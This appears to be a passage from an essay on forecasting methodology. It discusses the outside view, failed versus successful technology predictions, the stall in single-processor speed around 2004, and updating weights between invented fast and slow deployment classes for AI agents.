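Someone who expects a long delay because earlier hype failed should be able to name comparable technologies that arrived on time. Small driverless services, which Urmson forecast correctly, are one example. *The Outside View's Domain* mentions the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew after every earlier flying machine had failed. A sceptic who relied on that record would have been right about the earlier machines but would also have expected the Wrights to fail.

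If a sceptic can't think of any successes, the reason may be how they searched. Someone who looks up "failed technology predictions" will find only failures. It is safer to start from a list that somebody compiled for another purpose, such as every product at one trade fair in 2010, and find out what happened to each one.

Someone who relies on a smooth trend should name trends that broke. The speed at which a single processor carries out instructions in sequence rose for decades, through several changes of technology, then stalled around 2004. *Model Combination and Adjustment* cites this as a case where a detailed inside view would have forecast better than extrapolating the trend, though a reader asked whether anyone had actually predicted the stall.

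A researcher who reviewed the chip industry's published roadmaps replied in the comments that they had listed obstacles with no known solution, mostly caused by transistors leaking more current as they shrink, and had dated them about right. But the researcher found nobody who had said the trend would definitely stop. The 2001 to 2005 roadmaps still set processor speed targets that proved far too high, and the 2007 edition cut them sharply. So a forecaster who extrapolates the trend in agents' time horizons should look for known obstacles, such as a shortage of tasks that a program can check, and state how the forecast date would change if nobody overcomes them.

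Both should also say in advance what result would change their weights. With the invented classes, deployment within two years is about 350 times as likely under the fast class as under the slow one, so a believer in the slow class should agree to abandon it if that happens. Evidence against the fast class builds more slowly. Its weight falls only from 0.33 to 0.21 after two years without deployment, but to 0.04 after five. Anyone who still puts most of the weight on the fast class at that point should have to explain which input was wrong.
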